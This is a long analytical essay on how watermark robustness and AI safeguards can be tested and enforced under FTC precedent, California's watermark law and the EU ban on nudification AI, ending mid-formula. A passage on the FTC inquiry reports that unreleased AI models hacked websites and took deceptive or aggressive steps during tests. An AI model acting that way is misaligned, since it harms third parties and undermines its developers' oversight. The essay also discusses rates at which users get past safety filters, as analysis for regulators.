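StegaStamp's measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attacker. In WARP, Abud and colleagues found it the most robust of the watermarks added to finished images. Averaged over 39 attack settings, its decoder misread about 8% to 11% of the bits in each of five image collections. StegaStamp hides 100 bits, and detection at a false-positive rate of 0.01% requires 69 of them to match, so an average of about 90 matching bits passes easily.

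In the beige-box track of the NeurIPS contest, participants attacked a modified StegaStamp watermark, knowing which watermark it was. About 11 of the track's 300 images kept a detectable mark after the winning attack. Even if all 11 were among the 150 StegaStamp images, the attack removed the mark from about 93% of those images. The contest used a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is more lenient to the watermark than WARP's. Both results are sound, but a provider could cite WARP's to show that its mark is the best available, while a prosecutor could cite the contest's to show that removing the mark is not difficult.

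The verdict on the second result can also change with the choice of quality measure. The winning team's StegaStamp images averaged a PSNR of 28.1 dB and an LPIPS of 0.078. If a rule counted only removals that kept PSNR at 30 dB or higher, the average image would not count and the watermark would pass. The same images would, on average, meet a rule that instead required an LPIPS below 0.1, and the watermark would fail.

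### Why the results cannot be ranked

The tests differ in too many ways to conclude from their removal rates that a contest team, at 96%, beat UnMarker, at 57%.

| Test | Attacker | False-positive rate | Samples | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | None (ordinary edits) | About 1% for images and video | 5 per watermark | None in the results table |
| *UnMarker* | No knowledge, no detector | 1% to 2% | 100 per watermark | LPIPS and a comparison of whole image sets |
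| Shamshad and colleagues | No knowledge, or knows the method; daily scores | 0.1% | 300 per track | Eight measures combined |
| Abud and colleagues | Fixed list of 34 attacks | 0.01% | 1,000 from each of two collections | Several, reported separately |

Changing only the false-positive rate can reverse a test's result. In WARP, the detection rate for HiDDeN, an early neural watermark, was 82% when the detector could wrongly flag one unmarked image in ten, but 1% when it could wrongly flag only one in 100 million, with the same images and attacks. HiDDeN carries only 30 bits in that test, and an unmarked image matches each bit by chance half the time. The detector can accept 20 matching bits at the first rate but needs all 30 at the second, so a single damaged bit prevents detection. Longer marks can tolerate damage to a larger share of their bits. At a 1% false-positive rate, a 30-bit mark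 needs 73% of its bits to match, while a 256-bit mark such as PixelSeal needs only about 58%.

Thresholds don't explain every discrepancy. *Beyond Bit Matching* reports detecting HiDDeN in only 29% of unedited watermarked images, at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Kassis and Hengartner reported 100% at a looser threshold, but their decoder read more than 99% of the bits correctly, so nearly all of their images would have passed the stricter threshold too. The two papers probably tested different trained versions of HiDDeN under the same name, or used images that suited it to different degrees.

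Researchers also disagree about how to establish the false-positive rate. Abud and colleagues calculate it by assuming that the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses. They checked this assumption for one watermark against 100,000 unmarked photographs and found only small differences. However, *Beyond Bit Matching* reports that the usual formula was badly off for one scheme, so the threshold had to be set from measured scores instead.

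Detection after an attack also depends on picture size. Abud and colleagues ran the same attacks on five collections, and the average detection rate rose from 59% on the smallest pictures to 73% on the largest. Most detectors shrink a picture before reading it, which smooths out fine-grained damage, and larger pictures shrink more. The watermarks ranked in much the same order across the five collections. It is therefore reasonable to rank watermarks within one benchmark, but not to compare percentages from different benchmarks.

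Quality scores are the least settled part of these tests. Two of the most destructive attacks in WARP scored at or near the top on measures that judge a picture on its own, and some results scored better than the watermarked originals. The same attacks scored poorly on LPIPS, which compares the result with the original. A rotated photograph also scores poorly on LPIPS, though nobody would call it damaged. The choice of measure therefore decides whether replacing the picture with a different one counts as removing the watermark.

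Researchers also mostly cannot test the products that the laws regulate. Nemecek and colleagues point out that detecting SynthID-Text requires the settings used to generate the text, which Google gives out for deployed models only by application. OpenAI had earlier held back its text watermark. It deployed one in 2026 for users in the EU and others who opt in, but it also restricts access to its detector. So researchers usually test published schemes and hope that the commercial versions behave similarly.

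These results matter more because regulators have not chosen a test. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice names no marking technique, because no single one meets all four legal requirements, and it lets providers test with their own methods until common benchmarks exist. A provider with a mark like HiDDeN could then truthfully report either 82% or 1%, depending on the test it chose. Nemecek and colleagues want a shared library of tests for companies, regulators and auditors, followed by independent audits and penalties. They argue that the benchmarks must come first, since a rule can't refer to a benchmark that does not exist. They think the field already has enough research benchmarks but lacks an institution to adopt them.

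### What defenders reply

One reply from watermark developers is that the tests keep breaking old marks. HiDDeN dates from 2018 and StegaStamp from 2020, and WARP confirms that recent designs such as PixelSeal and InvisMark balance robustness and invisibility much better than most earlier ones. This objection has some force against headlines about UnMarker, which attacked seven marks but none of these newer ones. It is weaker against WARP, which tested the newer marks and still found none that withstood everything it tried.

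Providers can also embed the mark while the generator creates the picture, instead of adding it afterwards. In WARP, marks of this kind, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up far better against the most destructive group of attacks. Abud and colleagues recommend them wherever the provider controls the generator. California's law applies to such providers, so an enforcer could argue that a company that chose a weaker kind of mark could feasibly have used a stronger one. But marking during generation does not guarantee that a mark will survive. UnMarker reduced detection to 40% for Tree-Ring and 4% for Stable Signature, which both use this approach.

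Young and colleagues recommend combining signed metadata with a watermark that contains an identifier for the same record. If a website strips the metadata, people can use the identifier to find the record. This is a good remedy for accidental loss and helps people check the claims in a record. If someone deliberately tries to remove both, the combination is only as robust as the watermark.

Combining watermarks is a more direct defense against removal. Iqbal (2026), in *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking*, put HiDDeN and StegaStamp into the same image and attacked it with the two main components of UnMarker, one at a time. One of the two marks always remained readable. Applying both components in succession removed both marks but degraded the image more. The second result is more relevant because the full attack Kassis and Hengartner published already combines the two components.

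In *Made to Measure*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) let the provider state its requirements in advance: a list of attacks to survive, a maximum false-positive rate, a minimum image quality and a time limit. Their software, TAILOR, looks for a combination of up to three watermarks that meets them all and checks it on the provider's own images. It succeeded on 96% of 7,321 requests, with an average image quality of 41 dB. The best single watermark, tuned for each request, succeeded on 73%, and using all three every time succeeded on 94%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining watermarks, and a smaller part came from choosing the combination for each request.

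Extra marks also increase the chance of a false positive, because each additional reading gives an unmarked picture another chance to match. TAILOR therefore divides the allowed false-positive rate among the readings. If a 100-bit mark needs 69 matching bits for a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a detector that tries ten readings needs 72 in each to keep the same overall rate.

A TAILOR request is close in form to a security claim and much more specific than anything in the statutes. It covers only the listed attacks, which Li and colleagues test one at a time unless the request names a combination. A provider that met such a request could say precisely what its mark withstands. Whether that makes the mark "extraordinarily difficult to remove" would depend on who wrote the list and whether it included an attacker who knows how the combination works.

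## How the FTC decides whether security was reasonable and claims were true

California's enforcers would be applying a security standard that contains no numbers, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer-protection agency, already does. Since 2005, the FTC has used section 5 of the FTC Act to bring cases against companies that protected personal data poorly. Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and doesn't mention data security. *Unfairness* covers practices that cause unjustified harm, and *deception* covers misleading claims. The lapsed COPIED Act would have relied on the same agency.

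### The unfairness test

Congress left the word "unfair" open on purpose. The Third Circuit recounts the history in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the leading case on data security. In 1914, a Senate committee considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it because, even if the law named 20 of them, "it would be quite possible to invent others".

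For a time the FTC also asked whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous. On that basis it tried in 1978 to ban all advertising directed at children, and Congress responded by cutting off its funding for several days. In a policy statement of 1980 the FTC dropped morality and set out three tests for consumer injury. Congress wrote them into law in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if

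1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The Third Circuit described this as a cost-benefit analysis. For data security, it weighs the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of protection against what consumers would pay for stronger protection. The court used no symbols, but a simple version is easy to write. Suppose that a missing measure would have cut the yearly chance of a breach from p₀ to p₁, that a breach would cost consumers L, and that the measure would cost C a year. Leaving it out then looks unfair if

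(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

If a firewall would reduce the annual chance of a breach from 10% to 4%, and a breach would cost consumers $10 million, the firewall would prevent an average of $600,000 of harm a year. A company that went without it to save $50,000 would fail the comparison, but it would pass if the only effective measure cost $2 million a year. American courts make a similar comparison in negligence cases, known as the Hand formula after Judge Learned Hand.

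This calculation does not set a fixed failure rate. A 10% chance of a breach may be lawful if no affordable measure would lower it, while a 0.1% chance may be unlawful if changing one free setting would have removed it. The calculation also does not specify an attacker. The probability p₀ depends on everyone who might try to break in, from teenagers to foreign intelligence services, and on how often each of them tries. The unfairness test averages over all these attackers, whereas a security game measures how often one specified attacker wins. Estimating that average requires data about real attacks, and the Wyndham opinion contains no such estimate.

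### Three intrusions at Wyndham

Wyndham Worldwide licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and managed the computer systems that stored their guests' names, addresses and payment-card details. In April 2008, hackers broke into the network of one hotel in Phoenix, guessed logins and passwords until they got into an administrator's account on Wyndham's own network, and took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts. They returned in March 2009 and took card details for about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, when customers complained of fraudulent charges. Late that year, hackers broke in a third time and took details of about 69,000 customers from 28 hotels. According to the FTC, the breaches affected over 619,000 people in total and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

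In its 2012 lawsuit against Wyndham, the FTC alleged failings that needed little expertise to recognise. Hotels stored card numbers in readable text. At least one hotel's system accepted "micros", the name of the company that made the software, as both user name and password. Wyndham let a hotel connect a server to its network even though the server's operating system had not had a security update in over three years. It also failed to look for the malicious software from the first attack, which the hackers then used again.

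Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required. The Constitution entitles people to fair notice of what a law forbids before the government punishes them, and Wyndham claimed a right to know the FTC's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". Courts apply that strict standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law, but Wyndham had argued at least seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The Third Circuit accepted that position and held that Wyndham was therefore entitled only to notice of what the statute itself means.

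A civil statute that regulates business fails to give fair notice only if it is so vague as to be "no rule or standard at all". A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. The judges conceded that there would be borderline cases, but did not think Wyndham's was one. The FTC alleged that Wyndham used no firewall at critical points and no encryption for certain files, rather than that its firewalls or encryption were weak. The judges added that after the second intrusion, the risk of losing in court "should have been painfully clear".

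The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security had actually been unfair. Wyndham settled that December, so no court ever did.

The ruling suggests that a court would not strike down "extraordinarily difficult to remove" for vagueness alone, at least when cropping the picture removes the defendant's mark. The Third Circuit's opinion does not bind California's courts, but the constitutional rule about notice applies there too. A provider would have a better argument if an expert had removed its mark with an adaptive attack, because the judges did not address borderline cases like that.

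### Do settlements make law?

Wyndham might have learned from earlier cases what to expect. In 2006 the FTC had issued a complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, alleging that it stored data in a vulnerable format, failed to defend against well-known attacks, used weak passwords, and did too little to limit access between its computers and the internet or to detect intruders. The Third Circuit compared the two sets of allegations in a table, and each of these had a close counterpart in the case against Wyndham. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt software updates. The guidebook did not say that the law required any of them, but the court thought it could have helped Wyndham see the danger.

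*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that the FTC's settlements work much like common law, which judges make by deciding one case after another. The settlements do not bind other companies, but lawyers read them to predict what the agency will challenge next, and over time a vague standard acquires specific content. For example, over successive complaints, the FTC came to treat changing default passwords as part of "reasonable" security.

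But judges have tested very little of this, because nearly all the cases ended in settlement. A company may settle because a trial would cost more than the order, and it usually admits nothing. In traditional common law, a losing party can appeal and a later court can reject a bad precedent, but nobody appeals a settlement. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, put "common law" in quotation marks when referring to the FTC's version and wrote that the agency needed to reconsider how it develops and substantiates its claims.

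The Third Circuit partly agreed with each side. It accepted Wyndham's argument that consent orders, the documents companies sign when they settle, were "of little use" for understanding what the statute requires, since they admit no liability and govern the company's future conduct. It gave more weight to the complaints. Commissioners vote on each one, so similar companies can at least learn from it that the FTC considers such practices unlawful. The judges also worried it might be unfair to expect a business in 2008 to have read the complaints. When they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to look there for guidance, the agency's lawyer could offer no example.

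A more serious weakness for anyone who wants a test is that the FTC typically alleges that a set of failings, "taken together", was unreasonable. A reader cannot tell whether the weak passwords alone would have been enough for a violation, or whether good passwords would have prevented one. The complaints therefore do not give strictly necessary conditions for lawful security, let alone sufficient ones. They are also a one-sided sample, because the FTC publishes many examples of security it considers bad and very few of security it examined and found good enough. As a result, the cases are little help in locating the line between the two.

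### LabMD and the two experts

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005 someone, probably its billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. The manager had shared the "My Documents" folder, which from July 2007 to May 2008 contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, social security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. Between two and five million people were logged in to the file-sharing network at any given time.

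Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its help. To encourage the sale, Tiversa falsely claimed that the file was spreading. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC. Tiversa had also shared it with a professor studying data security in health care. According to Business Law Today's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”*, the court noted that there was no evidence that anyone else had obtained the information.

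The FTC issued a complaint in 2013. An administrative law judge, who hears such cases inside the agency, dismissed it because the FTC had not shown that the lapse caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners overruled the judge. They found that the disclosure was itself a harm to privacy and that exposing the file on the network was likely to cause substantial injury, reasoning that a small chance of a very large harm could count as "likely". When the appeals court suspended the order later that year, it doubted that the word could cover an event of low probability. This matters for putting numbers on the test because a 1% chance of losing $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $1 million are equal under the simple formula above, but may not be equivalent under the statute.

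The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, cancelled the order for good in June 2018. Tjoflat (2018), writing for the court in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, assumed without deciding that LabMD's negligence had been an unfair practice, so the court did not hold that bad data security is lawful or that the FTC has no power over it. According to the privacy blog of the training company TeachPrivacy, the court seems to have avoided a conflict with Wyndham by leaving this question undecided. The court also added a condition that the Third Circuit had not imposed. On its reading, a practice is unfair only if it also offends a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law, which here was the law of negligence.

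The court objected to the remedy. The FTC had ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed to protect the security, confidentiality, and integrity of personal information", with safeguards appropriate to its size and activities. Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to enforce this order, claiming that LabMD's program lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need *x*, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The judge cannot determine from the order which expert is right. Because the FTC has to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, it must lose.

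If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt *x* anyway, he would be changing the FTC's order in the middle of a hearing about whether LabMD had violated it. The FTC could then ask for *y*, and later *z*, until the judge was in effect managing the company. The penalty could reach $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, and the court reasoned that punishing someone for disobeying an order too vague to understand would deny them due process. It concluded that the order held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" and was unenforceable.

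This argument depends on the stage of the case. Judges and juries in negligence trials routinely choose between experts on reasonable care, but they do so to decide whether the defendant behaved badly enough to be liable. A vague standard is acceptable for that decision, as the Third Circuit had also found. An order comes afterwards and tells one party what to do on pain of a penalty, so that party has to be able to tell whether it is obeying.

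The two rulings suggest that a legislature may write a statute requiring watermarks to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but that a court would take a risk by ordering a provider to use such a mark without defining the phrase. Two experts could disagree about whether the provider's new mark complied, as they do about *x*, much as published tests of StegaStamp have produced conflicting results. To be enforceable, the order would probably have to name the edits the mark must survive, the detector's settings and the detection rate.

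Tjoflat thought the FTC could have obtained a narrow order telling LabMD to "eliminate the possibility" that employees could install unauthorised programs. A lawyer may find this wording clear, but a security engineer would not, because no computer system can completely prevent a determined employee from installing such programs. Although the wording names a specific act, it has the same defect as "permanent".

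### What the later orders specify

The FTC changed its data security orders after LabMD. Smith (2020), then head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, explained the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders*. He wrote that the orders had contained fairly standard language since the early 2000s, typically requiring a comprehensive security program and an outside assessment every two years. The law firm Wiley's briefing *FTC Touts Revisions To Its Data Security Orders* lists the three changes as more specific requirements, more accountability for the outside assessors, and a role for senior executives and boards.

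Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection* lists seven orders from 2019 that follow the new pattern. One is against DealerBuilt, which sells software to car dealers. An employee had attached an unsecured storage device to the company's network, and a hacker copied customers' unencrypted data. The table compares the DealerBuilt order with the LabMD order.

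| Subject | LabMD (2016) | DealerBuilt (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No specific duty | Social security numbers and financial account details |
| Testing | Regular testing or monitoring of key controls | A search for vulnerabilities every four months and a simulated attack every year |
| Devices | No specific duty | Secure installation, and an inventory at least once a year |
| Training | A topic for the risk assessment | At least once a year |
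| Outside assessor | A report every two years | The same, but the assessor must identify the evidence, and the FTC must approve the assessor |

Under the later order, the judge in Tjoflat's story would have an easier decision whenever the order listed *x*. If DealerBuilt left social security numbers unencrypted, no expert could testify that it had complied. The specific duties also follow from what went wrong. For example, the order requires an inventory of devices because an unsecured device caused the breach.

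However, the orders still include a general duty to run a comprehensive program, which is open to the same objection as before. Four lawyers, Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020), criticized the newer orders in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*. Two of them had represented Wyndham, so they were hardly neutral. It is also hard to tell whether the new wording would survive a challenge, because companies agree to these orders and then have little reason to contest them.

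None of the order's specific duties requires a particular result. DealerBuilt must have someone simulate an attack every year, but the order doesn't set a standard it must meet in the simulation.

### Two laws that list the safeguards

Legislators and agencies can also fill in "reasonable" before anything has gone wrong. The FTC's Safeguards Rule does this for financial businesses other than banks, including mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. The original rule asked for a security program suited to the business. The FTC rewrote it in 2021, and since June 2023 a covered company has had to:

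- put one qualified person in charge of security and assess its risks in writing;
- encrypt customer information, both in storage and when sending it over outside networks;
- require *multi-factor authentication*, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password, from anyone who enters its systems;
- monitor its systems continuously, or else commission a simulated attack every year and a search for vulnerabilities every six months;
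- dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legitimate need to keep it;
- prepare a written plan for responding to incidents and report to its board every year.

Companies with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers escape some of these duties.

Under the rule, a company that finds encryption infeasible may protect the data in another way, but its qualified person has to review and approve the alternative, so a named official makes the decision. California's watermark law, by contrast, uses the phrase "to the extent technically feasible" without identifying who decides or requiring anyone to write down the reasons, and an enforcer may have to reconstruct them years later.

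New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 is much broader. It requires any business that holds the private information of New York residents to maintain "reasonable safeguards", and describes a program that counts as compliance. Under that program, the business must appoint a coordinator, identify risks, train employees, choose capable contractors, test its key controls regularly and dispose of data it no longer needs. A business that already complies with certain other regimes, such as the federal rules for financial or health data, also counts as compliant. Small businesses need only safeguards that suit their size. The state attorney general enforces the Act and can seek up to $5,000 per violation. Private parties can't sue under it.

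The Act thus gives a sufficient condition for reasonable security, which the FTC's complaints never do. But the condition is partly circular, because the listed safeguards must themselves be "reasonable". A business that took every step properly could suffer a breach and still be in compliance. This is sensible for data security, since no company can promise that nobody will break in. A similar rule for watermarks would protect a provider that tested its watermark every year, whatever the tests showed, unless the law also required it to act on the results.

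### When the company writes the standard itself

In deception cases the FTC compares what the company claimed with what it did, so it doesn't need to decide how much security is reasonable. A claim is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. The Third Circuit quotes an FTC lawyer's summary of this rule, under which an advertiser without such a basis has deceived people "regardless of whether the claim is eventually proven true or false".

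Investigators can check claims about how a product works by examining the product. Henry Schein Practice Solutions advertised that its software for dentists encrypted patient data to the industry's standard. The FTC alleged that the software used a weaker method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends. The company paid $250,000 in 2016 to settle. Zoom told users that its video meetings had "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". In end-to-end encryption, only the participants hold the keys, but the FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that would have let it access the content of meetings. The FTC also alleged that Zoom generally used weaker encryption than it advertised. Zoom settled in November 2020.

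Both cases were fairly easy because the words had a settled technical meaning before the companies used them. No one had to attack Zoom to find out who held the encryption keys. "Extraordinarily difficult to remove" has no settled technical meaning, and it describes how a product performs under attack, which no one can learn by reading the design.

The case closest to watermarks concerns IntelliVision, which sold face-recognition software for home security systems and similar products. A burglar could try to open a face-recognition lock by holding up a photograph of the owner, so manufacturers add *anti-spoofing*, which tries to check that a living person is in front of the camera. IntelliVision claimed on its website that its technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

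In *Complaint, In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had no testing "sufficient to support its unqualified claim", and that its existing tests did not examine how the anti-spoofing worked for different demographic groups. The FTC did not allege that anyone had fooled the system. The same tests might have supported a more modest claim.

For other claims, the FTC had outside measurements. IntelliVision told customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market, but it had submitted the software to NIST, whose public results showed that it was not among the 100 best algorithms by one error rate. The company also advertised "zero gender or racial bias", but the same results showed that error rates varied by sex and region of birth. It claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000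 people and generated variants of those images.

Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that the FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. Under the *Decision and Order, In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company may not make any claim about how well its software detects spoofing unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim when it makes it. The order defines this as testing that is based on the expertise of professionals in the field, that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that experts generally accept as giving accurate and reliable results.

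IntelliVision must also record the dates, methods and results of all such tests, the number and source of the images and of the people in them, and any techniques used to alter the images. It must keep evidence that contradicts its claims as well as evidence that supports them. The order generally lasts 20 years.

These cover most of what a reader would want to know about a watermark test. The order leaves the company to decide which kinds of spoofing to try, how many attempts to make, how skilled the tester should be and how many failures are too many, but the company must keep its claims within what the tests support. If IntelliVision presented 300 photographs to the camera and the system rejected every one, the true rate of successful spoofing with such photographs could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The company could truthfully advertise that result, but no number of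 photographs would justify claiming that the system "cannot be fooled".

The requirement that experts generally accept a test could be hard to meet for watermarks. Face recognition has NIST's public evaluations, but watermark researchers have no common test. If the FTC put a watermark provider under an order like IntelliVision's, the company could reasonably ask which test it had to run.

### Recent orders and the inquiry into AI companies

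The data-security orders of 2025 followed the post-LabMD pattern. GoDaddy, which hosts websites, agreed to an order that became final in May. The FTC alleged that the company advertised its security but did not use multi-factor authentication, lost track of which systems needed updates and monitored them poorly. The order requires multi-factor authentication and a security program that an independent assessor reviews. In December the FTC announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, which stores school records, involving an alleged access-control failure similar to the password "micros". The FTC alleged that an intruder reached data on about ten million students by using the login of an employee who had left more than three years before.

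The FTC had by then also applied the unfairness test to an AI system. In a December 2024 announcement about IntelliVision, the FTC said it had banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. It had alleged that Rite Aid failed to implement reasonable procedures to prevent harm to customers. Among other failings, Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it to identify suspected shoplifters. The complaint concerned false positives, since many people were wrongly flagged.

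*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating both companies, which are among the developers of the most capable AI models, over safety. The investigation had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or took deceptive or aggressive steps during tests.

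The formal demands went out on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). These requests fit the two halves of section 5. Records of incidents and safeguards would help the FTC judge whether a company's practices were unfair, and marketing materials would show what the company had promised. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

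The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and it issues demands like these before deciding whether to sue. If it does sue, deception would probably be the easier claim, because the FTC can judge a developer by its own statements that its model is safe or its safeguards are robust, and ask what testing it had when it published them. A group of state attorneys general took this approach on the same day as the document demands, suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

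An unfairness case would face more obstacles. The FTC would need to show substantial injury to consumers, and a model that breaks into a website during a test may injure the site's owner without harming any of the developer's customers. That may not defeat the case, since LabMD's direct customers were doctors, not their patients. The FTC would also need to identify a measure the developer should have taken. With Wyndham it could point to firewalls, which nearly every competent company already used. Developers of advanced AI models have few measures that everyone agrees are both effective and cheap, so the first complaint in this area would have to establish some.

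### What a watermark case could borrow

The most useful idea in these cases is that of a known weakness with an inexpensive fix. An enforcer who uses it need only show that a provider chose a watermark that cropping removes, that researchers had published this weakness, and that a better watermark was available at little cost. The enforcer does not have to define "extraordinarily difficult". Choosing Yu2, the watermark that failed Kassis and Hengartner's cropping test, would be much like having no firewall.

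An enforcer could also borrow the duties about process and proof, which don't require agreement on how robust a mark should be. A settlement might require a provider to test its mark at fixed intervals, keep unfavourable results, and have an independent assessor explain the evidence behind a favourable report. If the provider advertised its mark as robust, the enforcer could ask for the tests it had when the advertisement appeared.

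But the FTC's cases deal mainly with a minimum standard, while California's phrase appears to require something near the maximum. Wyndham's hackers guessed passwords, and LabMD's file was available to anyone who looked. Access took so little effort in both cases that nobody had to decide how much effort a lawful system should withstand. That decision becomes unavoidable when a provider has done everything competent providers do and a specialist still removes the mark. Even the most concrete rules don't specify the amount of effort. The Safeguards Rule can require a simulated attack every year, but it sets no minimum for the attackers' skill or time, so a company may test its systems against a week's work by experts or an afternoon's work by a beginner.

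## Testing whether safeguards on AI models are reasonable and adequate

Like the FTC's Safeguards Rule, a newer European law does not specify how much attacker skill or time a protection must withstand. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A system that was not built to produce such material is banned only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" *safeguards*, meaning technical or organisational measures that stop the system from producing prohibited output or people from misusing it.

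### Two kinds of banned system

Article 5(1a) forbids a provider to put a system on the EU market in two cases. In the first, making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, as with "nudification" apps that undress the person in a photograph. A regulator doesn't need to measure the strength of any filter to ban such an app. (An app meant for people who agree to be shown naked can stay on the market, but it needs a reliable way of collecting and proving their consent.)

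The second case covers systems with other purposes. The law bans them only if all of the following are true:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the prohibited output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- a user can get that output without "significant technical modification";
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

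The law firm Paul, Weiss reads this as extending the ban to providers of general-purpose generative AI, as does Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Köver notes that a general-purpose chatbot drew the most public attention to the problem. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made countless sexualised fakes of real people, including children.

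The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the watermark rule. Small and medium-sized firms get the same concession. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

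The law defines a failure much more precisely than California's law defines watermark removal. The output must realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts, which recital 12 lists, or show the person in sexually explicit activity. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable body in an absurd setting counts and a cartoon does not. An edit to an existing intimate picture counts only if it exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Two people scoring the same outputs with these rules would probably agree on most of them, and the remaining difficulty is with the safeguards.

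### The law's phrases as test questions

The legislature explained the ban in recitals 10 to 16. Recitals are not binding on their own, but they guide how regulators and judges interpret the articles, according to the information page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The table shows the wording of Article 5(1a) beside the questions a tester would have to answer.

| Wording | Test question | What recital 12 adds | Still open |
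|---|---|---|---|
| "reasonably foreseeable" | Which users, trying what? | Known misuse counts, and so do foreseeable ways around the safeguards | How skilled and persistent these users are |
| "reproducible" | How many attempts, and does the output recur? | Nothing | The number of attempts, and whether a method or a single request must work again |
| "significant technical modification" | What may the tester change? | The same limit applies to ways around the safeguards | Whether size, effort or effect makes a change significant |
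| "reliably prevent" | How often may the safeguards fail? | They must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood | The rate |
| "correct observed or reported misuse" | What does the provider do after a report? | The correction must be reasonable for the system and the way the provider released it | The deadline, and whether anyone must test again |

Recital 12 also gives the two adjectives separate meanings. Preventive measures must be *reasonable* for the specific AI system. They are *adequate* if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The second condition for adequacy makes Article 5(1a) stricter than the watermark laws, under which a provider that uses the best feasible watermark probably complies even if the mark is weak. Article 5(1a) contains no exception for what is technically infeasible, so a provider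 that uses the best available filters could still break it if ordinary users easily get past them.

Such a provider would probably argue that nobody can reasonably ask for more than the state of the art. Recital 14 gives this argument some support, since it defends the ban as proportionate partly because providers need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. But measures must be both, and the most that anyone could reasonably do may still be inadequate. In that case, the provider would have to withdraw the feature or the system. That result is plausible for a ban on sexual abuse material but would be strange for a duty to label pictures.

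The recital is also softer than the article in that its phrase "sufficiently reduce" allows some failures, which the article's "reliably prevent" might not. A court would probably read the two together and accept a low failure rate, but neither text specifies one. The word "demonstrably" at least implies that somebody must have evidence, much as the FTC expects a company to have tests that support its advertising.

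The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The new guidelines will complement its existing ones on the AI Act's other prohibitions. The existing guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. Providers therefore have to meet the standard now, though its official interpretation may still change.

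### How many attempts

Suppose a tester finds that 3% of requests for prohibited imagery get past a system's safeguards. The provider could describe this as 97% prevention. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a user who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability

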